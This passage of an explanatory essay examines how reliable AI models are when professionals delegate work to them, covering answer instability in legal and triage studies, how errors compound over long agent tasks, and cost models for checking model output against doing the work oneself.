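Users can't reliably detect such changes from their impressions. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes a study of 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes that rated both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because users had come to expect more. The accountant would do better to keep a few old ledgers with summaries she knows are correct and run them through the model again from time to time. She would need to run each one several times, since a single bad result could be chance.

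### Five hundred split appeals

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) measured how much models' answers to hard legal questions vary. They took 500 US federal appeals in which a panel of judges had split over who should win. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and to change the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked three leading models of 2024 who should win, asking each question 20 times with identical text and temperature 0.

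Claude 3.5 gave different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed, and on many of their unstable questions GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 gave the same answer almost every time. o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, changed its answer on 14 of 50 questions. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of the changes because the companies don't reveal how their servers work. The figures are historical, since all these models are now out of date.

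A changed answer to such a question isn't necessarily an error. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis, only differences in the weight given to each argument. In one case, the law allowed a restriction on commercial speech only if it was no broader than necessary. The model's answer was sometimes that the restriction met this standard and sometimes that it didn't. The judges in the actual case had also disagreed. Mik (2024) argues in *Caveat Lector* that many legal questions have more than one defensible answer, which can make it hard to tell whether a model has made a mistake.

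The £6,000 deposit is different, because no accountant would defend counting it as March income.

Legitimate disagreement can still mislead a client. When judges disagree, they publish a majority opinion and a dissent, so anyone can see that the case was close. A lawyer who asks a model once gets one analysis, with no sign that the next run might favour the other side. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to a Virginia judge who lost his post for deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin. The comparison is a little harsh, since a model at least gives sound reasons, but it could give equally sound reasons for the opposite result.

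Close cases also explain only part of the variation. If they were the main cause, the three models should have changed their answers on largely the same questions, but all three changed on only 24. That is about twice the 11.5 expected by chance, but far fewer than the 252 on which Gemini 1.5 changed its answer. Most of the instability was specific to one model, so a lawyer who consulted only that model could easily mistake its quirks for real doubt about the law.

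Newer models also change their answers on more routine legal work. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on 30 questions about ten contracts, asking each question 12 times across four sets of conditions. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer every time on 25 of the questions. Changing how many judgments it had to make, or their order, altered 7 of 90 answers in one comparison and 5 of 90 in another. But 6 to 9 of 90 answers differed between repeats under the same conditions, so the test can't separate the effect of presentation from chance. These questions are quite unlike split appeals, so the result doesn't show whether newer models are steadier on hard cases.

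Instability also depends on how researchers extract the answer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article, recalculated results from an earlier study by Choi. In one scenario, the verdict would flip at least 28% of the time with one method and at most 3.5% with another. A single percentage therefore can't describe how unstable a model is on legal questions.

### Repeated triage

A changed answer can do immediate harm in triage, the process of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 invented cases to six AI services on 15 August 2026. They used the ordinary web versions in Chinese, with three separate conversations per case. Two urologists classified the answers as recommending the emergency department, a routine appointment or home observation.

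GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same recommendation all three times in 94% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 78%, and the other services in between 84% and 96%. In most mistakes, the service confused a routine appointment with home observation, but a few mistakes were more serious. In 25 of the cases, the patient needed the emergency department immediately. Kimi 3.0 recommended something else in one of its three answers to one of these cases. Claude did so in 5 of its 75 answers to them, across three cases. A patient with one of these conditions could have received the right advice or dangerous advice depending on which conversation she had.

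These are small numbers, and percentages from a few cases can mislead. Cai and colleagues mention an earlier study, which reported that ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that this figure comes from just four case descriptions, each presented in 16 variations.

Medicine has legitimate disagreement too. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), clinicians chose one of four levels of urgency for 112 psychiatric cases, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63.1% of the time. The researchers treated a case as clear if at least 75% of its raters chose the same level, and as an "edge" case if nearly all chose one of two neighbouring levels. This distinction is a sensible way to judge a model's inconsistency.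 A model that alternates between neighbouring levels on an edge case varies no more than the clinicians do, but if it does so on a clear case, at least some of its answers are probably wrong.

### What determinism would not fix

A model that always gave the same answer to the same request could still be wrong every time. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 each of 50 telephone triage cases ten times and asked it to choose one of five levels of urgency. The model was right all ten times on 28 cases, changed its answer on 10, and gave the same wrong answer all ten times on the other 12. Most of its errors overstated the urgency, which would send people to emergency departments unnecessarily.

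Reproducible output would have made the answers to the ten changing cases consistent but not necessarily right, and it would not have corrected the 12 that were always wrong. Giving the model the relevant nursing guideline helped much more, making it right every time on 43 cases and wrong every time on only one. This improvement may be larger than it would be elsewhere, because the researchers work for the company that built the triage system in the study and the guideline's publisher also wrote the cases. Letting the model search the web instead made it slightly more accurate but less consistent, and its answer changed on 13 cases.

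Determinism also wouldn't stop answers from changing when a request is presented differently. In *Reliability without Validity*, the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability on one benchmark. Yet it changed its verdict on 19% of that benchmark's answer pairs when their order changed, and on 37% of pairs in another benchmark. Determinism wouldn't hold across updates either, because even Thinking Machines Lab's repeatable calculations can give different results on different hardware or software versions.

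On close questions, determinism could hide useful information. If a lawyer runs a model 20 times and it names one side 12 times and the other 8, the lawyer learns that it doesn't clearly favour either. A deterministic model would name the same side every time. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes a related debate about using models to find the ordinary meaning of words in a statute. Critics of this use say that models aren't always reproducible and that their answers may not accurately measure how people understand the words. Determinism would address only the first criticism.

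Running a task several times can therefore warn a user that an answer is doubtful, but agreement between the runs is weaker evidence that it is right. In the experiment by Janiszewski and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave the same triage answer all ten times in 40 cases, and was right in 28 of them (70%). In the ten cases where its answer changed, 49% of its answers were right. If the accountant ran her ledger ten times, she would know to check the deposit if one summary treated it differently, but she would get no warning if all ten counted it as March income, even if that was wrong.

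## How errors build up over long delegated tasks

A triage question or a one-page summary involves one request and one answer, but many delegated jobs have dozens of steps, and later steps use the results of earlier ones. Suppose the accountant asks an agent to prepare the furniture maker's annual accounts. The agent has to sort a year of entries into categories, match them to bank statements, correct any mismatches and calculate the final figures. If it puts the £6,000 deposit in the wrong category near the start, every total that includes that category will also be wrong.

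### Multiplying the chances

The simplest estimate of the risk supposes that each step succeeds with the same probability r, whatever happened before it. The chance that all n steps succeed is then:

rⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.366. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%. (pass^k multiplies probabilities in the same way, but for repeated runs of a whole task.)

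Small improvements in accuracy per step therefore let an agent finish much longer jobs. At 99% per step, the agent has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, and at 99.5% that rises to 138. A test of single steps would show the same improvement as only half a percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses this point to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

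The formula assumes that every step is equally difficult, that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, and that nobody repairs mistakes. Real work can break all three assumptions. Recording a bank fee is easier than deciding when a deposit becomes income. An agent that has misread the ledger once may go on misreading it, or it may find that its totals don't match the bank statement and go back to fix the cause.

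Differences in difficulty can make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake on half of its 100-step jobs, and gets each step wrong 2% of the time on the other half. Its average error rate is 1% per step, so the formula predicts that 37% of jobs will succeed. But the agent completes all the easy jobs and 13% of the hard ones, or 57% overall. Most published results are averages over easy and hard tasks, so they can show the same effect.

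### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of how success declines with length are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For most of its tasks, it pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to the results:

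chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, its *50% time horizon*. Its *80% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts 80% success. Both horizons are measured in the time a person would take, and the agent's own working time is usually several times shorter.

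In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3 hours. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), but for Mythos Preview it is less than a fifth. The gap was proportionally wider for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

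The wide gap between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons probably arises because task length is only a rough guide to difficulty. In METR's tests on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent like this fails some short tasks, which lowers its 80% horizon, and completes some long ones, which raises its 50% horizon.

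The two horizons can also move separately for a while. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the 50% horizon jumped with Claude Opus 4.5 while the 80% horizon stayed at around half an hour. A user who needed dependable results would have gained little from that jump. METR finds that the two trends are very similar over a longer period.

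Even an 80% success rate is far below the 99.9% or more that Rabanser and colleagues think high-stakes work requires. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Any extrapolation to 99% also depends on the choice of curve. With the headline 50% horizon of 16 hours, the simple formula gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80%, gives less than 4 minutes.

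The headline figures are uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its May task set, because the best models had solved most of the hard tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They need no knowledge of the client or of earlier conversations, and a computer can mark them.

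*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements on 20 November. The Information reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (cited in Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). The models did much worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment. They had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

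Results from everyday work are also lower. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

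Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that benchmark trends greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI's staff choose which jobs to give their agents and may give them harder ones as they improve. But a firm that wants to delegate its accounts should still give more weight to results from real work than to a horizon measured on programming puzzles.

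OpenAI's success rates also fall more slowly with task length than the simple formula predicts. By that formula, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete about 21% (0.46²) of six-hour tasks. The measured rate for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%.

### Twenty edits to the same document

Office work often involves editing the same file repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied what happens when nobody checks the file between edits. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, published in April 2026, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, Python programming, crystallography and music notation.

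The benchmark contains 310 sets of real documents, about six for each domain. Each set has a main document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten possible edits, and some related files that the model doesn't need. Every edit comes with an instruction that reverses it. In one accounting example, the main document is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model first splits it into a separate file for each expense category. Then, in a new session, it merges those files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so the researchers can measure errors without writing a correct answer for each task.

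In the main experiment, each of 19 models completed ten of these round trips (20 interactions) on each document, always working on its own previous output. For every domain, the researchers wrote software to score how much of the original content survived. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it.

All the models damaged the documents. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, 80.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 73.1% and GPT 5.4 with 71.5%. On average, the 19 models lost about half of the content. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for delegated work in a domain if it scores at least 98% at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain in which most models (17 of 19) were ready.

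Models often completed several round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. Laban and colleagues call any drop of at least 10 points a critical failure, and such failures caused about 80% of the total loss. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly changed it, which is harder to notice. An accountant might notice a missing ledger page but easily overlook a few altered amounts.

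Scores fell much further with longer documents. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% with documents of 1,000 tokens, but 59.9% with documents of 10,000. Removing irrelevant files helped somewhat, raising GPT 5.4's final score in the main experiment from 71.5% to 77.8%. Both effects were small after two interactions and grew with further interactions.

Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse than without them, by an average of 6 points. A model that can run code can change one line without rewriting the whole file, but these models often rewrote files by hand anyway, and using the tools filled their working text with extra material. GPT 5.4 relied on code more than the older models did and lost only about 3 points, finishing at 68.3%.

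After the paper attracted a lot of attention, the researchers clarified its claims in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of overall capability or user satisfaction. They write that commercial systems can reduce the loss by checking the work repeatedly, coordinating the steps with other software and using domain-specific tools, and they stress that their own tools were much simpler.

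This is a reasonable defence of commercial products, but the researchers give no figures for how much of the loss these measures prevent. The original results still apply quite directly to someone who pastes a ledger into a chatbot, asks for a change, and pastes the unchecked answer back in for the next change.

### Testing the formula

In DELEGATE-52, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of the content after one round trip. If it had kept the same share on every trip, as the simple formula assumes, it would have had 0.968¹⁰, or 72%, left after ten round trips. Its actual score was 80.9%.

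| Model | Score after one round trip | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |

All 19 models finished above the prediction. The formula applies only loosely here, because the scores measure the share of content that survived rather than the chance of success. Critical failures allow a stricter comparison, since each run either has one or doesn't. Gemini had a critical failure in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs. At that rate, 49% of runs should have had at least one after ten round trips, but only 38.1% did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the formula predicts 77%, but the measured rate was 49.7%.

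The losses slowed as the work continued. Gemini lost 13.4 points over the first ten interactions and 5.7 over the next ten. In a longer experiment, GPT 5.4 lost about 27 points over the first 20 interactions and another 14 over the next 80, though its score never leveled off for long.

This doesn't mean the models became more careful. Some documents and edits are probably much harder than others, so the fragile documents were damaged early and the sturdy ones survived. Laban and colleagues also had to repeat edits, because most documents came with fewer than ten, and a document that survives an edit once is more likely to survive it again. A fragile document could still lose content as fast as the formula predicts, or faster.

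The table also shows why a short trial is a poor way to choose a model. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after one round trip but almost 16 points apart after ten.

### Evidence that failure speeds up

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that agents can fail faster than the formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and analysed 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. With a standard agent setup, average accuracy was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes and 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

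Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than compounding alone would explain. They treat tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as those of up to 5 minutes. On this basis, compounding alone would have reduced Qwen3 30B's accuracy from 75.8% on the short tasks to 33% on the longer ones, but it fell to 22.2%.

In the paper's own table, however, eight of the ten models did better on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes than the formula predicts under the same fourfold assumption. Qwen3 30B is one of the two exceptions. The formula predicts that DeepSeek V3 would fall from 92.9% to 74%, but it fell only to 84.8%. Fourfold is also a low estimate, since even a 30-minute task is six times as long as a 5-minute one. A higher estimate would lower the formula's predictions and make the models look better by comparison.

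Khanal and colleagues also point to runs that ended before the agent had completed the first part of the task. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. The researchers take this as evidence that one mistake leads to another. But it could equally mean that the longest tasks were harder from the start, since an agent that fails at the first part hasn't had much time to build up errors.

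The study's clearest result is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a programming task of the same length needs 15 to 25. With credit for partly finished work, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest programming tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

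*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) controlled the number of steps directly. It gave nine models artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of payments or following a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. A curve of the form rⁿ fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by the standards of late 2026.

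In the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising risk of failure, but some of the decline may come from earlier mistakes rather than new ones. The first mistake typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. For example, an agent that gets a balance wrong at step 5 may carry the wrong balance forward even if it does all the later arithmetic correctly.

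The chain task gives better evidence that errors can build up faster as a task gets longer. Qwen2.5-72B completed every chain of four links, 87% of those with eight, and 13% of those with 16. From its result at eight links, the formula predicts 76% at 16. These figures are rough because each comes from a small number of runs, probably about 15, since all the results on this task are close to multiples of one-fifteenth. Two models did better at 16 links than at eight. Still, a fall from 87% to 13% is too large to be chance.

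*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports that models become less accurate per step as the number of steps grows, even when they are given the necessary knowledge and a plan. Long texts aren't the only cause, since performance in Mittal's experiment fell faster when the model could see less of the history. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad for important observations, but it didn't improve any of the ten models' results on long tasks.

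The projections in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* are harder to use. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success of 42% over 8 steps and 24% over 100. Raising 0.61 to those powers would instead give about 2% and practically zero. The paper gives no formula for reliability per step and doesn't explain how Mittal derived the projections from it.

Mittal may have projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results. A few combinations with near-perfect reliability would keep the average up at 100 steps, even if most others had fallen to zero. In that case, the 24% wouldn't be the chance of success for any particular agent, and a firm couldn't use it to decide how long a task to delegate.

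These results support the formula only as a first guess. It was too pessimistic for averages over varied work, in DELEGATE-52 and in most of the results of Khanal and colleagues, but too optimistic for some models on a strict chain of steps where one error ruined the result. The accountant can't know in advance which case her annual accounts resemble, so she would have to test the agent on jobs of the same kind and length.

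### Repair, checkpoints and tests

Errors build up over a long task only if they go uncorrected. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, and a check after each step catches nine out of ten mistakes, which the agent then corrects. The rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to about 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from about 37% to 90%, even though the agent still makes mistakes at the same rate.

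A *checkpoint* is a saved version of the work that has passed a test, so the agent can return to it after a mistake. Without checkpoints, an agent that fails a test at the end has to start again. If the test is perfect and each attempt has a 37% chance of passing, the agent will need 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. If it instead tests and saves its work every ten steps, it only has to repeat the last ten after a failure, and will need about 111 steps on average.

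Agents can sometimes fix mistakes without help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Mistakes are easier to fix in programming because a program that doesn't work often produces an error message. But newer agents still often fail to recover from setbacks, as Li and colleagues found in their business tasks.

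After each edit to a ledger, a simple software test could confirm that the number of entries and the total of all amounts are unchanged. This would catch a deleted entry or a changed amount, unless two changes cancelled out. It would be especially useful against the large, sudden losses in DELEGATE-52. It wouldn't catch the £6,000 deposit in the wrong category, because that error changes neither the number of entries nor the total.

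Asking the same model to check its own work may not catch the deposit either. The calculation above assumes that a check has an independent chance of catching each mistake. If the model treats deposits as income when they arrive, it may approve the error every time, much as GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer ten times in some of the triage cases. A check against a separate record, such as a list of kitchens the firm has delivered, would be more likely to find the error. A person can also review the work between steps, though people miss errors too.

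The accountant can also avoid creating a long chain of dependent steps. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because each can be done on its own. Her forty monthly summaries are similar, since a mistake in one client's summary doesn't affect the next. For the annual accounts, she could have the agent process each month separately from the original ledger and test each result before combining them. Some months might still contain errors, but a mistake in March wouldn't carry through to December's figures.

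None of this works for steps that nobody can undo. An agent can restore yesterday's version of the ledger, but it can't take back a payment it has made or an email the bank has already read. Any test has to come before those steps.

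## When handing over a task is justified

Testing an agent's work before it sends a payment takes time, and so does doing the work without an agent. A professional deciding whether to delegate can do the work herself, accept the model's output unchecked, or check the output and redo whatever is wrong. The best option depends on how much time and money each takes on average, and on the average harm from the errors that get through.

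### The cost of each option

Suppose a lawyer in New York has to summarise a commercial lease for a tenant. Five quantities describe her choice besides her own error rate, h:

- c is the cost of doing the work herself.
- e is the model's error rate.
- L is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- v is the cost of checking the model's summary.
- m is her *miss rate*, the share of the model's errors that she fails to catch.

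The expected costs are then:

doing it = c + hL

accepting it = eL

checking it = v + e[mL + (1 − m)c]

The last formula counts the effort of checking every time. When the model is wrong, she either misses the error and the loss follows, or catches it and redoes the work. The formula assumes that the redone work is correct and that the model is free to use.

Suppose the summary takes $200 of her time and she gets 1% of such summaries wrong. The model gets 5% wrong, checking its work costs $60, and a missed error, such as a wrong renewal date, costs $10,000.

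| Option | Work and checking | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it herself | $200 | $100 | $300 |
| Accept it unchecked | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Check it, missing 20% of errors | $68 | $100 | $168 |
| Check it, missing 60% of errors | $64 | $300 | $364 |

The best option depends on her miss rate. If she misses one error in five, checking is by far the cheapest option, but if she misses three in five, writing the summary herself is cheaper. The two options cost the same at a miss rate of about 47%. The assumption about redone work hardly matters, since giving that work her usual 1% error rate would add less than $5.

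The size of the loss also matters, because the more a missed error costs, the better she must be at catching errors for delegation to be justified. If a missed error cost only $1,000, accepting the summary unchecked would cost $50, compared with $78 for checking it at a 20% miss rate and $210 for doing it herself. Unchecked delegation would then be sensible, even though the model makes five times as many mistakes as she does. If a missed error cost $100,000, checking would beat doing the work herself only if she missed fewer than about 23% of errors. For still larger losses, this limit approaches 20%, because the choice then depends almost entirely on whether the errors that survive her check (5% × m) are rarer than her own 1%.

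These sums include the whole loss, whoever suffers it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses the same three options when a worker chooses between them but her employer bears most of the loss. Suppose the lawyer would personally lose only $1,000 from a $10,000 error. Her own expected cost is $50 if she accepts the summary unchecked and $78 if she checks it, so she accepts it unchecked. She can make this choice without being lazy or trusting the model too much, but it raises the total expected cost from $168 to $500.

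Huang and colleagues also prove that small differences in the ability to catch errors can lead to completely different behaviour. In the lease example, a lawyer who misses 45% of errors should delegate and check, while one who misses 49% should do the work herself. They also show that a more capable model can lower the quality of some people's work, because poor checkers are tempted to delegate tasks they would have done better themselves. One remedy they propose is for employers to reward checking directly where they can observe it.

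Penalties for unchecked work have a similar effect, because they shift more of the loss onto the person making the choice. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers now check AI-written briefs before filing them because the penalties for not checking outweigh the effort of checking. Some still do not. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites a database of more than 2,200 incidents involving AI hallucinations in legal work.

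### From inconsistency to distrust

The cost comparison relies on the model's average error rate. Someone who distrusts inconsistent models can object that an average says too little about the one summary on the lawyer's desk. In full, the argument has three premises:

1. Relying on an unchecked output is justified only if there are grounds for thinking that this particular output is sound.
2. Past success on similar cases is weak evidence if the model's behaviour varies.
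3. The model's stated confidence doesn't separate good outputs from bad ones well enough.

If all three are true, the lawyer has nothing to go on until she checks.

The first premise is too strict for someone with many small cases. Suppose the accountant has a model sort 2,000 receipts, it gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake costs £5. She should expect to lose £200, and if the mistakes are independent, she will rarely lose more than about £260. She has no special reason to think any particular receipt is in the right category, and she doesn't need one. A single decision with a 2% chance of a £10,000 loss also has an expected cost of £200, but the client will lose either nothing or the full £10,000, because there are no other decisions to average the loss over.

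Even the user with many small cases needs the errors to be fairly independent. If the model misfiles every receipt from the firm's largest supplier, she could lose far more than £260.

People often use a record of many cases to decide about a single grave one. Passengers board a plane because planes of that type rarely crash, without inspecting the engines. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues that statistics can't help at all in the single grave case, because a generated document is one particular piece of writing and not a sample from a larger set. He is right that one good brief is little evidence about the next, but the passengers rely on a record of many flights. A rate can justify acting even where it doesn't justify the belief that all is well. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery shouldn't borrow against the prize, although many philosophers would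 deny that she knows she has lost. Delegation is also an action, so it requires odds that are good enough for the stakes.

The second premise is wrong about why the lawyer's evidence from past cases is weak. She has too little of it, and it goes out of date. Statistical sampling is designed to handle random variation around a steady error rate. If a model has summarised 100 leases without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 3%, since a model that got 3% wrong would do this only about one time in twenty. But high-stakes work needs much lower error rates. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the lawyer would need about 3,000 correct summaries in a row. She is unlikely to have that many comparable leases with known answers, and the company may change the model before she has finished checking them.

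Published evidence doesn't fill this gap for legal work. Williams examined the rules and guidance on AI that apply in New York's courts, which tell lawyers to understand the limits of their tools. He finds that existing studies measure how often particular tools failed at one point in time (e in the cost formulas), but not how serious the failures were (L) or how likely someone was to catch them (m). A lawyer doing the calculation for her own work would have an outdated figure for e and would have to guess L and m.

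The third premise has the most support. Most agents in the Princeton study gave confidence ratings that barely distinguished success from failure on customer-service tasks. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found a similar weakness in models answering questions about Indian contract law, where the rate of errors made with high confidence peaked at 31.7%. The models did well on long-established principles and historical cases but badly on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the law on enforcing contracts. In that study, the topic of a question predicted errors better than the model's confidence did, so a lawyer could sensibly check every answer about recently amended law, however confident it sounded.

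The lease example shows roughly what "well enough" would mean. Suppose the model marks a tenth of its summaries as doubtful, and the lawyer, with her 20% miss rate, checks only those. This saves an average of $54 per summary in checking costs, but each unmarked error costs $10,000. Checking only the marked summaries is cheaper than checking all of them if the marked tenth contains at least 86% of the wrong ones. Confidence ratings that are only slightly better than chance fall far short of this.

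The argument therefore holds for a professional who has one serious case, little relevant experience with the model and no way to recognise a bad output except by checking it, but not for someone who has thousands of small cases and a reliable estimate of the average error rate.

### People are inconsistent too

Inconsistency alone does not rule out delegating a task to an AI model, because human professionals are also inconsistent and clients trust them anyway. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects evidence of how much professionals' judgments vary when they should agree. At one insurance company, underwriters independently set premiums for the same five invented customers. Their premiums typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as people at the company had expected.

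Several studies have given people and models the same cases. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, used a 2017 survey in which 137 doctors rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to discuss various preventive services with two invented patients. Seven models took the same survey 137 times, each time in the role of a doctor with a given age, sex and experience. The models' ratings varied much less than the doctors'. The typical standard deviation was between 0.40 and 0.55 for the models, depending on the patient and the length of the visit, and between 0.77 and 1.39 for the doctors. These figures don't measure the models' consistency on identical requests, because the role changed each time, but the changing roles should have made the models look less consistent.

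Doctors can also differ widely in how often they are right. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) compared how eight doctors and eleven models placed 30 invented patients in three categories of heart risk. It scored their agreement with a committee of cardiologists, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Individual doctors scored from 0.15 to 0.93, and their pooled answers scored 0.52. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.69. With only 30 patients, the margins of error overlap, so GPT-4o may not have been better than the average doctor. But a patient could easily have been assigned to a doctor who was less accurate than GPT-4o.

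Research on law gives similar results. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, describes a problem about which jurisdiction's law applied. Human judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules correctly every time. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal 31 US federal judges had already considered. A sympathetic description of the defendant swayed the judges somewhat but didn't affect GPT-4o.

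Posner doesn't conclude that models would make better judges. He points out that law students also apply rules rigidly and that few people would want them as judges. The models' consistency may also depend on the question, since leading models in 2024 often changed their answers on the split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme studied.

These comparisons favor the models in one respect, because they mostly compare the variation among many people with the variation within a single model. Two doctors may disagree because they trained differently, even if each would give the same advice tomorrow as today. It would be fairer to compare a group of doctors with a group of different models. *Generative Gap Filling* made this kind of comparison for legal interpretation and found much more disagreement among people than among models from different families. But for a client who always uses the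 same accountant, what matters is how often that accountant would contradict herself, which these studies didn't measure.

The objection still holds against anyone who treats human work as the safe default. In the lease example, the lawyer's own 1% error rate accounts for $100 of the $300 cost of doing the work herself. If she made mistakes as often as the model, that cost would rise to $700, and even accepting the model's summary unchecked would be cheaper.

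### Why human errors may be easier to manage

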